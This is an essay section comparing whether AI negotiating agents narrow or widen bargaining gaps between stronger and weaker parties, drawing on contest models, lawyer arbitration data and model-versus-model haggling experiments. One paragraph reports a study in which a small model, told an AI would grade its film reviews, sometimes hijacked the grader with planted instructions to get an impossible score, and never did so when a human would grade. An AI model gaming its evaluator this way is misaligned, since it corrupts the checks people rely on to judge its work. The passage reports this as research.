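Data can widen the gap further. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a dominant firm uses private data to build better agents, which attract more users, who generate more data. Releasing models openly doesn't break the loop, because computing power, engineers and expertise still determine how much each user gets out of a model.

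*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* cites early evidence that the less capable agent predictably loses when AI agents negotiate with each other. Its larger concern is domination, in which people with resources use their agents to gain lasting power over people without. But the paper leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequalities, because online platforms already have tremendous power over their users and agents could do a lot to reduce it.

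Better AI negotiators may also help only up to a point. Sharp and colleagues point out that a basic tier may be good enough for most purposes if the gains from better models taper off, and that running many near-identical agents brings sharply diminishing returns. Settling on a price between 40 and 80 isn't a hard problem, so once both delegates can find the obvious trades and recognise the common tricks, more computing power may not change the price much.

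### The attacker picks the target and the moment

A manipulator can look for the person with the worst negotiator and approach them on a bad day, so defenders have to be ready for anyone at any time. AI makes the manipulator's search much easier. Hammond and colleagues describe coordinated agents that send personalised manipulative messages to many people and adjust their tactics to the replies. Several agents that seem independent may also persuade someone whom a single agent wouldn't.

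Suppose a person's AI catches 99% of attempts to manipulate them, and they face one attempt a week. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41%. If a better model catches 99.9% of attempts, but attempts become cheaper and the person faces ten a week, the chance is still 41%.

Wide but incomplete access to AI advisers can protect the people who have one without making others any safer. If nine in ten households have a good adviser, a human fraudster who phones at random will waste most calls, but an AI that can phone everyone will still reach every household without one.

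A delegate also gives manipulators a new target. They might get it to reveal its principal's reservation price, or to accept terms that the principal would reject. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to hijack other models with planted instructions. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as high as possible. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases, and managed to get a score of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried this when told that a human would score them. Both models are old and weak. The technique came from the training documents, but nobody told the model to use it.

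Defenders also have some advantages. A company that discovers a new manipulation tactic can update millions of delegates at once to resist it. Dafoe and colleagues point out that an agent can ignore a communication channel that does it more harm than good, so a principal could tell a delegate to reject all unsolicited offers, though it would miss a few good ones. Clifton treats whether attack or defence will have the advantage in future as an open question.

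However, defences may arrive late. The Cooperative AI Foundation course gives the example of seat belts, whose importance would have been hard to predict before the first car accidents.

### One formula for both positions

Economists often describe a struggle over a prize with a contest function, which Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbying. If A has skill a and B has skill b, A's share of the prize is

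aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ).

The exponent r measures how strongly skill affects the outcome. At r = 0, each side gets half regardless of skill. At r = 1, the shares are proportional to skill, and as r rises further, the more skilled side takes nearly everything.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, show why functions of this kind suit arguments as well as fights. They derive the function from how an audience, such as a court, updates its beliefs on the evidence each side presents. In their version, the truth and the audience's biases also affect the result, so a tenant with good evidence can beat a more skilled landlord.

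Suppose A has a skill of 1 and B has a skill of 4. Without AI, and with r = 1, A gets 20%. The table shows what happens when both have an AI negotiator.

| What the tool does | New skills of A and B | A's share if r = 1 | A's share if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to each | 6 and 9 | 40% | 23% |
| Adds 5 to A and 10 to B | 6 and 14 | 30% | 7% |
| Multiplies each by 5 | 5 and 20 | 20% | 1.5% |

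Equal access can therefore double the weaker side's share or cut it to a thirteenth of what it was. The formula is consistent with both positions, which differ over whether tools add to skill or multiply it, and over how much the tools raise r.

The chess comparison corresponds to multiplying both skills by the same factor while r stays the same. The gains cancel out, but A still gets only 20%. The match becomes more even only if the tool raises the weaker side's skill by a larger percentage.

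The formula also roughly shows how much each of the four arguments matters. At r = 1, A still does better than before if B's version adds twice as much as A's, and B's version would have to add more than four times as much to push A below 20%. If B's version still adds twice as much but r rises, A is worse off than before once r passes about 1.6, compared with about 3.4 when both versions add 5. A better version for B therefore hurts A much more when skill also counts for more.

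Getting the tool first is an advantage even if both sides eventually have it. While only B has it, A's skill is 1 and B's is 9, so A gets 10% at r = 1. Any terms B fixes then will give A that 10% rather than the 40% A could get later.

Scruples can put one side at a disadvantage even when both sides are equally skilled and have the same AI tool. Suppose both start with a skill of 4, and the tool adds 5 for a side that uses all its features but only 3 for a side that won't use the manipulative ones. The scrupulous side's share then falls from 50% to 44% at r = 1, and to 32% at r = 3.

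B also gains by choosing a target who has no tool. At r = 1, B with a skill of 9 gets 90% against someone with no tool and a skill of 1, compared with 60% against someone whose tool has raised their skill to 6.

Some evidence from other kinds of work suggests that AI adds skill rather than multiplying it. Sharp and colleagues cite studies of firms in which AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff. But those staff used AI as a tool, and it is far from clear that the effect would hold for agents that run whole tasks with little human input. If a delegate does all the bargaining, its principal's skill may hardly matter compared with the difference between the two delegates.

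It is easier to see why r might rise. Human bargaining involves a lot of luck, as when a tired clerk waives a fee or a buyer forgets to ask for a discount. Software doesn't get tired or forget, so it removes some of the accidents that used to help the weaker side. Skaperdas and Vaidya's model suggests that r could also rise if both sides understood their audience better. In the model, if they know exactly which way the audience leans, the side that puts in more resources wins with certainty, which corresponds to an infinite r. The audience is a third party, though, so this applies more directly to a court or an arbitrator than to a private sale.

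According to Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith in *The Paradox of Power*, poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they have reason to fight harder. The richer side widens its lead only when the outcome depends heavily enough on what each side puts into the fight. A tenant may make up for a lack of money by spending every evening on a case, but this will help less if the outcome depends on computing power.

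The formula describes how a prize is divided, but not how large it is. In the law-library experiment, joint gains were 84.4% higher when both sides had AI. If the surplus of 40 in the sale grew by that much, a 20% share would be worth 14.8 instead of 8. A weaker party can therefore gain from wide access in absolute terms even if its share doesn't change.

### An even match can be expensive

So far the two skills have been free. Suppose instead that a and b are what each side spends on its negotiator, and that they compete for a prize of value V. When both spend the same amount x, spending one more unit raises a side's share by about r/(4x), which is worth rV/(4x). This is worth doing as long as it brings in more than 1, so spending rises until each side spends

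rV/4.

This holds for r up to 2. In the sale, where V is 40, each side spends 10 to win 20 at r = 1, and so keeps 10. At r = 2, each spends 20 and keeps nothing. For higher values of r, neither side can settle on a fixed amount, and their combined spending on average equals the whole prize. In the earlier example, where each side spent 8 and kept 12, r was 0.8.

An uneven match can waste less than an even one. Suppose r is 1 and each unit the stronger side spends has the same effect as four from the weaker side. Each side then spends 6.4, leaving the weaker side with 1.6 and the stronger side with 25.6. Making them equal raises what the weaker side keeps to 10, but reduces what they keep in total from 27.2 to 20. A society that cares about the weaker side may still think this worthwhile, despite the lower total.

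These figures depend on each side always being able to buy a bit more skill. If everyone used the same version for a flat subscription, spending would stop at the subscription price. The figures also overstate the waste if some of the spending helps to find terms that suit both sides. The cost of an even match is therefore most worrying when users pay for the amount of computing they use and the parties are mainly dividing a fixed sum.

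### What would settle the dispute

Theory alone can't show whether negotiation tools add skill or multiply it, or how high r will be. Five questions matter most:

1. When both sides use the same tool, does the weaker side catch up, or does the more skilled side also get more out of the tool?
2. How much does a stronger model gain over a weaker one, and does the gain taper off as both improve?
3. What are better data and moving first worth, and how much of that advantage remains after the other side catches up?
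4. Do ruthless users do better than scrupulous ones once failed deals and damaged reputations count against them?
5. Can a person's own AI protect them from manipulation, including attempts to manipulate the AI itself?

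## What happens when both sides use the same tool

Lawyers offer the longest record of what happens when both sides of a dispute can usually hire the same kind of help. Like an AI negotiator, a lawyer bargains for whoever pays. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) tested whether opposing lawyers cancel each other out. Ashenfelter and Bloom released an early version, with less data, in 1993.

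### When both sides hire a lawyer

The main data come from New Jersey, where police and fire unions took wage disputes with their towns to arbitration between 1978 and 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and the arbitrator had to pick one of the two. In the 814 cases with records of who had a lawyer, employers won 41% of the time when neither side had one, 71% when only the employer did, and 19% when only the union did. When both sides had lawyers, employers won 45% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 41%.

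Ashenfelter and colleagues found similar patterns in earlier studies of three other kinds of dispute:

| Dispute | Result shown | Neither side has a lawyer | Only this side | Only the other side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police and fire wages, New Jersey | Employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Dismissals of union members | Union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Civil claims, Pittsburgh | Share of the claim that the plaintiff gets | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
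| Child custody, California | Mother gets physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

The result differs from that of a dispute without lawyers by 11 to 36 points when only one side has a lawyer, but by only 4 to 10 points when both do. The custody figures are the least reliable, because fathers who hire lawyers may already be the ones who want custody.

The evidence that lawyers cancel out is imprecise. Both sides went without a lawyer in only 61 of the New Jersey cases, so the 4-point difference there has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Lawyers also were not assigned at random, and they may turn down weak cases. Ashenfelter and colleagues cite trials that randomised offers of legal help, including one in which tenants who received an offer had significantly fewer bad outcomes. But those trials offered help to only one side, so they can't show what happens when both sides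 have it.

Lawyers cost the union about $5,000 per case and the employer up to $15,000. The union's members and the town's taxpayers could therefore spend about $20,000 in total on a case, even though the average outcome was much the same as it would have been without lawyers.

Neither side could safely save the money. In the paper's model, a lawyer shifts the award by *a* in the client's favour and costs *x*, both as a share of the wage bill. Compared with a dispute without lawyers, the payoffs are:

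- *a* − *x* for a side that has the only lawyer
- −*a* for a side that faces a lawyer without one
- −*x* for each side if both have one

As long as the gain from a lawyer, *a*, is larger than the fee, *x*, each side does better by hiring one whatever the other does. When both hire one, the gains cancel and each side ends up at −*x*. In New Jersey, a lawyer for the union raised the arbitrator's preferred pay rise by 2.1 percentage points, and a lawyer for the employer lowered it by 2.5. Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that the fee was worthwhile for a group of only five to ten employees.

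In the Pittsburgh figures, a plaintiff with a $1,000 claim could expect $600 if neither side had a lawyer and $650 if both did. A lawyer on the usual one-third fee would take about $217 of the $650, leaving the plaintiff with $433. The defendant would pay $50 more than if neither side had a lawyer, plus their own lawyer's bill. But if only the defendant had a lawyer, the plaintiff could expect just $240.

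An AI negotiator on a cheap flat subscription would make *x* very small and remove most of this waste. It would also give people more reason to use one, so over time most people probably would.

In New Jersey, the share of cases in which both sides had lawyers rose slowly, from 30% in 1978 to 67% in 1990–95. Over the whole period, only one side had a lawyer in 41% of cases, and in about three-quarters of these the employer was the side without one. Price is unlikely to be the main reason, since most towns could afford a lawyer. Ashenfelter and colleagues suggest that employers were slow to learn how much going without a lawyer hurt them, or held back in the hope that unions would do the same. So for more than a decade, both sides could hire lawyers, but often only one did.

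AI could shorten the delay before the second side gets the same help. Arbitration cases in New Jersey often lasted months, and a side that hired a lawyer late had less time to benefit. A customer can open their own AI agent within a minute, but only if they realise that the company's chat agent is haggling.

Besides winning cases, lawyers seem to have helped by talking overconfident clients down. In the first six years, employers with a lawyer made final offers about 0.6 percentage points more generous, but this effect later disappeared. An AI adviser could do the same for a user who overestimates their case, if it tells them so.

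The law-library experiment used the same four conditions, with AI in place of lawyers, and produced a similar pattern. But joint gains rose in that experiment, while the two sides in each New Jersey dispute had nothing to trade because they were arguing over a single number. Ashenfelter and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers might increase joint gains in disputes over several issues.

Averages also can't show whether the two sides were evenly matched in individual cases. If unions and employers were equally likely to hire the better lawyer, employers would win about 45% of cases even if having the better lawyer decided most of them.

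### The same model with different instructions

AI allows a stricter test because researchers can give every participant the same negotiator. Imas, Lee and Misra did this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Their participants each wrote a "strategic playbook" for an AI agent, which then haggled with other participants' agents over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000.

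Each participant wrote instructions for both roles. They saw examples of good and bad playbooks and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions. Their bonus depended only on how much surplus their agents won, so everyone had the same goal, and differences in taste or risk tolerance shouldn't have affected the results.

When researchers matched agents built on the same model with different counterparts, the results depended systematically on who had written the agents' instructions. The differences were therefore more than the random variation that occurs when a language model receives the same instructions repeatedly. *Agentic Interactions* reports that the writer of the instructions mattered as much as, and often more than, the information and code that the agents shared. Outcomes were at least as spread out as when people haggled over the same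 car themselves.

A person's gender and personality helped predict how well their agent did, although the agents had no information about either. Imas and colleagues found that people's individual characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, while embeddings (numerical summaries of text, here presumably the instructions) explained 63%. The wording therefore seems to matter a great deal, but the researchers could only partly predict who would write good instructions.

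Some characteristics had the opposite effect from when people haggled directly. The paper calls the skill involved "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue what its user wants. In the contest formula, a shared model may partly replace people's old bargaining skills with a different skill, rather than adding to or multiplying them. A confident haggler may write worse instructions than someone who gives in too easily in person.

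Sharing a model probably doesn't make everyone equally good at negotiating, because some people write better instructions for it. But this skill, machine fluency, should be much easier to copy than a talent for haggling. A good playbook posted online or built into a company's product could bring weak writers close to strong ones.

The participants in the car experiment saw a good example and still got different results, but they had little reason to work hard on their instructions. They earned a bonus of about $2 for an even split in both roles, and would have earned $4 for taking the whole surplus both times. The stakes in a real sale would be a thousand times higher.

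Some of the spread in outcomes probably came from agents that couldn't reach a deal, rather than from some people exploiting others. Outcomes bunched at an even split and at zero, which is what both sides got if the talks failed.

### Agents that know little about their owners

In the car experiment, everyone knew exactly what their agent should try to get. In real life, an agent often has to find this out, and Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well agents do so.

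Anthropic employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. Claude, the company's AI model, chatted with each of them for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each person's agent, also running on Claude, then pitched, haggled and made deals with other people's agents on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

The participants also ranked ten books by how interested they were in each, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's. The two agreed on 61% of pairs, and random guessing would give 50%. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the average agent put about 27 in the right order, only about five more than chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

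The agents traded well given the information they had. The market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their owners. Equal access doesn't solve this problem. If every agent has equally little information about its owner's tastes, neither side has an advantage, but people still get books they don't much want.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model made more difference to how well an agent negotiated than the instructions did.

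Colleagues swapping books have little reason to deceive each other. An agent that knows little about its owner could do more harm in a hostile negotiation. If a tenant's agent doesn't know that the tenant needs two more weeks in the home far more than the deposit, the landlord's agent can offer to return the deposit and present this as a generous concession.

Even when delegates are well matched, their users may do worse than if they shared a single agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, built four simulated environments in which several users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served them all. The problems varied by model and environment, and included agents stalling as teams grew, overriding other users' requests and making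 unsupported claims about other people.

Designating a leader and stating priorities clearly improved results when agents shared a budget. For group orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped. The users were simulated and the tasks involved coordination more than bargaining, so the results may not carry over to a dispute. But they suggest that two parties with equal delegates could both end up worse off than with a mediator.

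### Why the studies disagree about instructions

Imas and colleagues found that instructions mattered a lot, while better models made "not much of a difference". Anthropic found that the model mattered more in its book market. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an earlier market for employees' belongings, aggressive instructions had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for asking prices.

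These results conflict less than they seem to, because a factor appears to matter more when it varies more in the sample. Suppose that one step up in the quality of the model and one step up in the quality of the instructions are each worth $200 on a car. Instructions will appear to matter more in a study where they range over five steps and models over only one, and models will appear to matter more if those ranges are reversed.

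Instructions probably varied most in the car experiment, where participants had to write a whole playbook themselves and some must have done it badly. Project Deal relied much less on people's writing, because Claude interviewed participants and their answers shaped each agent's instructions. In the reruns of Project Swap, the researchers chose the instructions. Employees of an AI company also probably differ less in machine fluency than the public does.

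The studies also differed in which parts of the instructions they varied. An order to negotiate hard may change an agent's tone without changing its offers. A playbook can set the opening offer, the size of each concession and when to walk away. In Project Deal, the asking price was part of people's instructions to their agents, so once the analysis accounts for it, the remaining effect may come mostly from tone.

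The goods differed too. In the car sale, the agents had only a price to settle, and a playbook can largely determine how they reach it. In a market for different books, an agent has to work out who might want what and which swaps are possible. That gives a better model more chances to outperform a weaker one. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies tested it directly.

In all of these experiments, people gave instructions or answered questions at the start, and then the agents bargained without them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which studies AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiations with several parties, points out that earlier work on autonomous negotiation ignores how much control users have. Someone who can step in during the talks could correct a bad instruction, but could also panic and accept a poor offer that their delegate would have refused. The car results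 may therefore overstate how much the initial wording matters when people use the tool as an adviser.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on an international competition to write prompts for AI negotiators. Because the agents all ran on one model, the results can show which instructions do well but not how much a different model would have changed the outcome. To compare the effects of model and instructions, researchers would need to test a wide range of models, each with instructions from a wide range of people, in the same market.

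### What an equal model leaves unequal

A shared model can give both sides the same knowledge of tactics and ability to state a case, so a manipulator who relies on the other side's ignorance should lose much of their advantage. But the model can't make the two sides' circumstances equal.

Even when both sides use identical agents, the side with the better alternative still gets the better price. In the car sale, a buyer who finds another dealer selling the same car for $20,000 could expect an even split at $19,000. A buyer who needs a car by Monday and has no time to shop around would pay $20,000.

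The buyer also has to tell the agent about the other offer. If the buyer forgets, the agent will treat $22,000 as the limit and might accept $20,500, which is worse than walking away.

People often don't know their own limits. A tenant may never have worked out what moving would cost, or whether a relative could take them in for a month. A company's purchasing department usually settles its limits and priorities before talks begin. Even if both sides used the same model, the company's agent would start with clear instructions and the tenant's with a rough guess. A manipulator could exploit the tenant's uncertainty, for example by exaggerating how hard it would be to move.

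Skill in instructing looks like the easiest of these differences to reduce. A company can supply good default instructions, or have the AI interview its users as Anthropic did. Helping people work out what they want takes more of their time, and the 61% agreement in Project Swap suggests that five minutes isn't enough. Alternatives are the hardest to equalise, because they depend on money, time and who else is willing to deal. An agent can still search for options its user has missed, and a rival's offer gave the Verizon customer something to bargain with. But a better search won't help a tenant who can afford only one of the available flats.

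## How much a stronger model gains over a weaker one

Outside experiments, the two sides of a deal will often use different models. A company may pay for the best one available while its customer uses a free app. If the widening position is right, the better model will then take most of the surplus. Several groups have tested this by having stronger models bargain with weaker ones, and the size of the gap depends heavily on what they are bargaining over.

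### A market where some agents were weaker

The test closest to everyday life is Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026. Sixty-nine employees in its San Francisco office each got $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking back with anyone.

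Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same people and the same goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants filled in a survey before learning which market was real and how the markets differed. They then exchanged the goods traded in the real one, an all-Opus market where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

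Opus agents did better in three ways:

- People completed 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.001).
- Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item (p = 0.030).
- Opus buyers paid $2.45 less for the same item (p = 0.015).

The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each price difference was roughly an eighth of the mean. One person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

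The extra deals may matter more than the prices. The average person took part in five or six deals per market, so two more is a big difference. But other people might otherwise have made some of those deals. The all-Opus market with the real exchange produced 186 deals, while the other three markets, two of which included Haiku agents, averaged about 199. If stronger agents created a lot of new trade, the all-Opus market would probably have had more deals than the others. Four markets are too few to be sure, but Opus agents may mostly have reached the good deals first.

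People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked the results without knowing which was which. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance.

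It isn't very surprising that people didn't notice a difference of a few dollars on second-hand goods, which have no obvious right price. But these participants could compare four sets of results, while an ordinary customer sees only one and never finds out what a better agent would have achieved. That weakens Krier's argument that competition will keep agents good because users can drop a bad one.

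Telling an agent to bargain hard had no comparable effect. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from asking for about $26 more at the start. Their items were no more likely to sell, and buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less.

The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market especially competitive. The price estimates cover only items that sold, so if Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the estimates overstate how much better they were at haggling. Still, participants in the mixed markets got their model at random, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the results.

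### Haggling over a price

Project Deal shows how prices changed, but not how the parties divided the surplus. Simulated sales can show this, because researchers set the highest price the buyer will pay and the lowest the seller will accept. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models haggle over goods from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A deal could benefit both sides in 400 of the listings, but not in the other 200.

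| Model | Share of the surplus as buyer | Share of the surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

These figures are averages over all opponents, so they understate the worst mismatches. Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 11.6% of the surplus when buying from o3, while o3 got 32.3% when buying from another o3. In the earlier sale with a surplus of 40, the buyer would gain 4.6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.9 with o3, so a buyer facing o3 has a strong reason to use o3 too.

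Even then, the buyer gets less than a third. The seller names the first price in this experiment, and o3 gained much more from that than some other models did. When both agents were DeepSeek-V3, the buyer got 48.5%. If both sides switched from DeepSeek-V3 to o3, they would still be equally matched, but the buyer's share would fall by a third. A higher exponent in the contest function would produce this pattern, in which an existing advantage counts for more as both sides improve.

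As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller, so it still closed 95.6% of the possible deals. All five models received the same written advice on tactics, including advice to open aggressively, but they still didn't negotiate equally well.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, did worst on cheap items, where a smaller surplus leaves less room for mistakes. It got 17% of the surplus when the buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when the limit was in the highest, while o3 got between 44% and 50% in every fifth.

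In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues ran a similar test with cars, electronics and homes. They also compared six sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and found that the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than if the two agents had been equally capable.

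The 2% is a percentage of the price, while the table gives shares of the surplus, so the 2% is a larger effect than it looks beside them. In Imas and colleagues' car sale, an even split meant a price of $20,000 and a gain of $2,000 for the buyer. Paying 2% more would cost the buyer $400, a fifth of that gain.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If this held generally, it would favour companies, which do most of the selling. But the two price effects in Project Deal were almost equal, and in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament the gap between the best and worst model was 23 points for buyers and 27 for sellers. The difference Zhu and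 colleagues found may come from their set-up, in which only the seller knew the wholesale cost, or from how weak GPT-3.5 is.

### More than 30 models, and more time to think

It takes more than a handful of models to show whether bargaining skill rises steadily with general ability. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. They ranked the models by LMArena Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, so their measure of ability didn't depend on bargaining. In the three kinds of game, the models divided items, negotiated a treaty or decided together which projects to fund.

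More capable models increased the joint surplus and also took more from weaker opponents. Play turned from fair to exploitative at a capability level within the range of the leading models at the time. A gap between two mediocre models may therefore matter less than a gap that involves one of the best.

A Princeton senior thesis of the same name, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), explains what "fair" means here. In the item and treaty games, the fair outcome is the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains, the same score the mediator used in the sale between 40 and 80. In the funding game, the fair outcome divides costs according to how much each party benefits.

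Mismatches did less damage in some games than in others. The later-listed conference version reports that treaty bargaining stayed more stable than the other two games when models differed in ability. In the thesis, however, the treaty game showed some of the strongest signs of exploitation. The protective effect of treaties may depend on the models tested or the measure of exploitation, so it is too early to rely on it.

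*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also found that better models sometimes did worse when the parties' interests conflicted most. But in groups of more than two, the thesis's preliminary experiments suggest that a stronger agent can keep or even extend its advantage, partly by forming coalitions. Krier hopes that delegates for many residents could band together against a factory, but the factory's agent may also be better at building coalitions.

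Zhang, Chen and colleagues varied how much text a model could write to itself while reasoning, which is the main way to use more computing power during a negotiation. Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve results. If that holds up, a phone company can't get better terms simply by letting its agent reason a hundred times longer than a customer's. It needs a better model, and its customers may be able to rent the same one. The company could still use its computing power beforehand, for example by rehearsing tactics in thousands of simulated calls.

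### A smaller share of a larger total

If stronger models both create more surplus and take a larger share of it, the weaker party can get a smaller share and still end up better off. Suppose a supplier and a shop negotiate over price, delivery and payment terms, and the best possible deal would be worth 100 to them in total. The figures below are invented.

| Who has the better model | Total surplus | Supplier's gain | Shop's gain | Shop's share |
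|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 35 | 35 | 50% |
| Only the supplier | 90 | 52.2 | 37.8 | 42% |
| Both | 98 | 49 | 49 | 50% |

When the supplier upgrades, the shop's share falls by 8 points, but its gain rises from 35 to 37.8 because the supplier's agent finds trade-offs that both basic models missed. The shop is better off as long as it keeps more than 38.9% of the new total, since 38.9% of 90 is the 35 it had before.

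The supplier does best when only it has the better model, gaining 52.2 compared with 49 if the shop upgrades too. It would therefore rather keep the shop from upgrading, even though that wastes 8 of the possible surplus.

How often the weaker party comes out ahead depends on how much the total value can grow. Three studies give a rough idea. In Bergemann and colleagues' study, the parties negotiated only a price, so the total could hardly grow. Sellers using Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 94.9% of possible deals, and sellers using o3 closed 95.6%.

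A stronger model makes a little more difference in supply contracts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over both quantity and payment in 9,840 negotiations. The companies' basic models achieved 91.0% of the possible surplus, and their flagship models achieved 98.9%.

A stronger model has the most to gain in deals with several terms. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used cases from a business-school negotiation course, including a job offer with several issues to trade. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.754 for total surplus and GPT-5 scored 0.960, while pairs of MBA students averaged 0.874.

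| What the parties negotiate | Growth in the total with the stronger models | Share the weaker side must keep, starting from half |
|---|---|---|
| A price | 0.7% | 49.6% |
| Quantity and payment | 8.7% | 46.0% |
| A job offer with several terms | 27.3% | 39.3% |

The last two rows overstate the case that the weaker side benefits, because they compare two weak agents with two strong ones. If only one side upgrades, the total will probably grow less.

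In price haggling, buyers lose much more from getting a smaller share of the surplus than they gain from its growth. The average buyer got 42.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers and 23.0% from o3 sellers. Counting failed talks, a buyer in the sale with a surplus of 40 could expect about 16.1 against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.8 against o3.

The weaker side probably loses in the supply contracts too. When a stronger and a weaker model from the same company swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the division shifted by about 17 points. If that puts the weaker side about 8.5 points below half, it keeps 41.5%, less than the 46% it needs to break even. In deals with many terms, the weaker side could gain or lose. In the law-library sale, joint gains grew so much when both sides had AI that a side could have dropped from half to 27% and still broken even.

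Disputes over a tenant's deposit or a customer's fee fall mostly in the first row. The people whom supporters of wide access most want to help will often be bargaining over a single sum like this, so a stronger opponent has little to offer them in return for a smaller share.

A weak model can also agree to a deal that is worse than no deal. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, basic models accepted contracts that lost money for one party 19.2% of the time, mid-tier models did so 0.6% of the time, and flagship models never did. In Bergemann and colleagues' 200 listings where no deal made sense, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit 11.5% of the time when o3 was the buyer. Stanford HAI describes an agent that had a $500 budget for an iPhone and bought one for $900.

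These mistakes are the most harmful but also the easiest to prevent. A few lines of ordinary software can check each offer against the principal's limit and block any that breaks it. Liang and Xu recommend such automatic checks for weaker models.

### Ways to narrow the gap without a bigger model

The split also depends on traits of a model other than its general ability. When two copies of the same model negotiated in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Two parties who agree to use the same model for fairness would therefore still have reason to disagree about which one, since the seller would want OpenAI's and the buyer would want Qwen.

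Which company made a model could matter more than how capable the model was. When flagship models from different companies met, Gemini kept 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen's flagship, also a highly capable model, kept only 27% as a seller. When two companies' models swapped the buyer and seller roles, the split shifted by 7 to 18 points, about as much as when a stronger and a weaker model from the same company swapped roles.

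People can therefore gain an advantage without paying more, but only if they know which model suits their role. A company that negotiates thousands of contracts can test every model on the market. A customer who picks the top model on a general leaderboard could end up with one that sells poorly, and the next update might change the ranking.

Instructions about patience mattered even more. In Liang and Xu's game, a deal is worth less the later it comes, and each agent's instructions state how quickly the value falls for each side. These settings explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the split, and the models' ability, the type of buyer and who made the first proposal together explained the other 10%. It costs no money for an owner in a hurry to tell an agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time.

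The trick would probably work less well outside the experiment. Each agent knew how patient the other was supposed to be, whereas in a real negotiation the other side can't see the instructions and has little reason to believe a claim of endless patience. If everyone used it, the advantage would tend to cancel out and leave everyone with longer talks.

Better software around the model can help too. In *PieArena*, some agents had what the researchers call a harness. One part of it kept track of what each side seemed to want and intend, and another planned a goal and tactics for each round. In the job-offer case, the weaker models gained far more from it:

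| Model | Total surplus without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |

The harness cut the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 from 0.206 to 0.110, as we would expect if the levelling position were right. But each model in this test negotiated with a copy of itself, so the scores measure how well two equals solve a problem together, not whether Gemini 2.5 Flash with a harness could match GPT-5 when negotiating against it.

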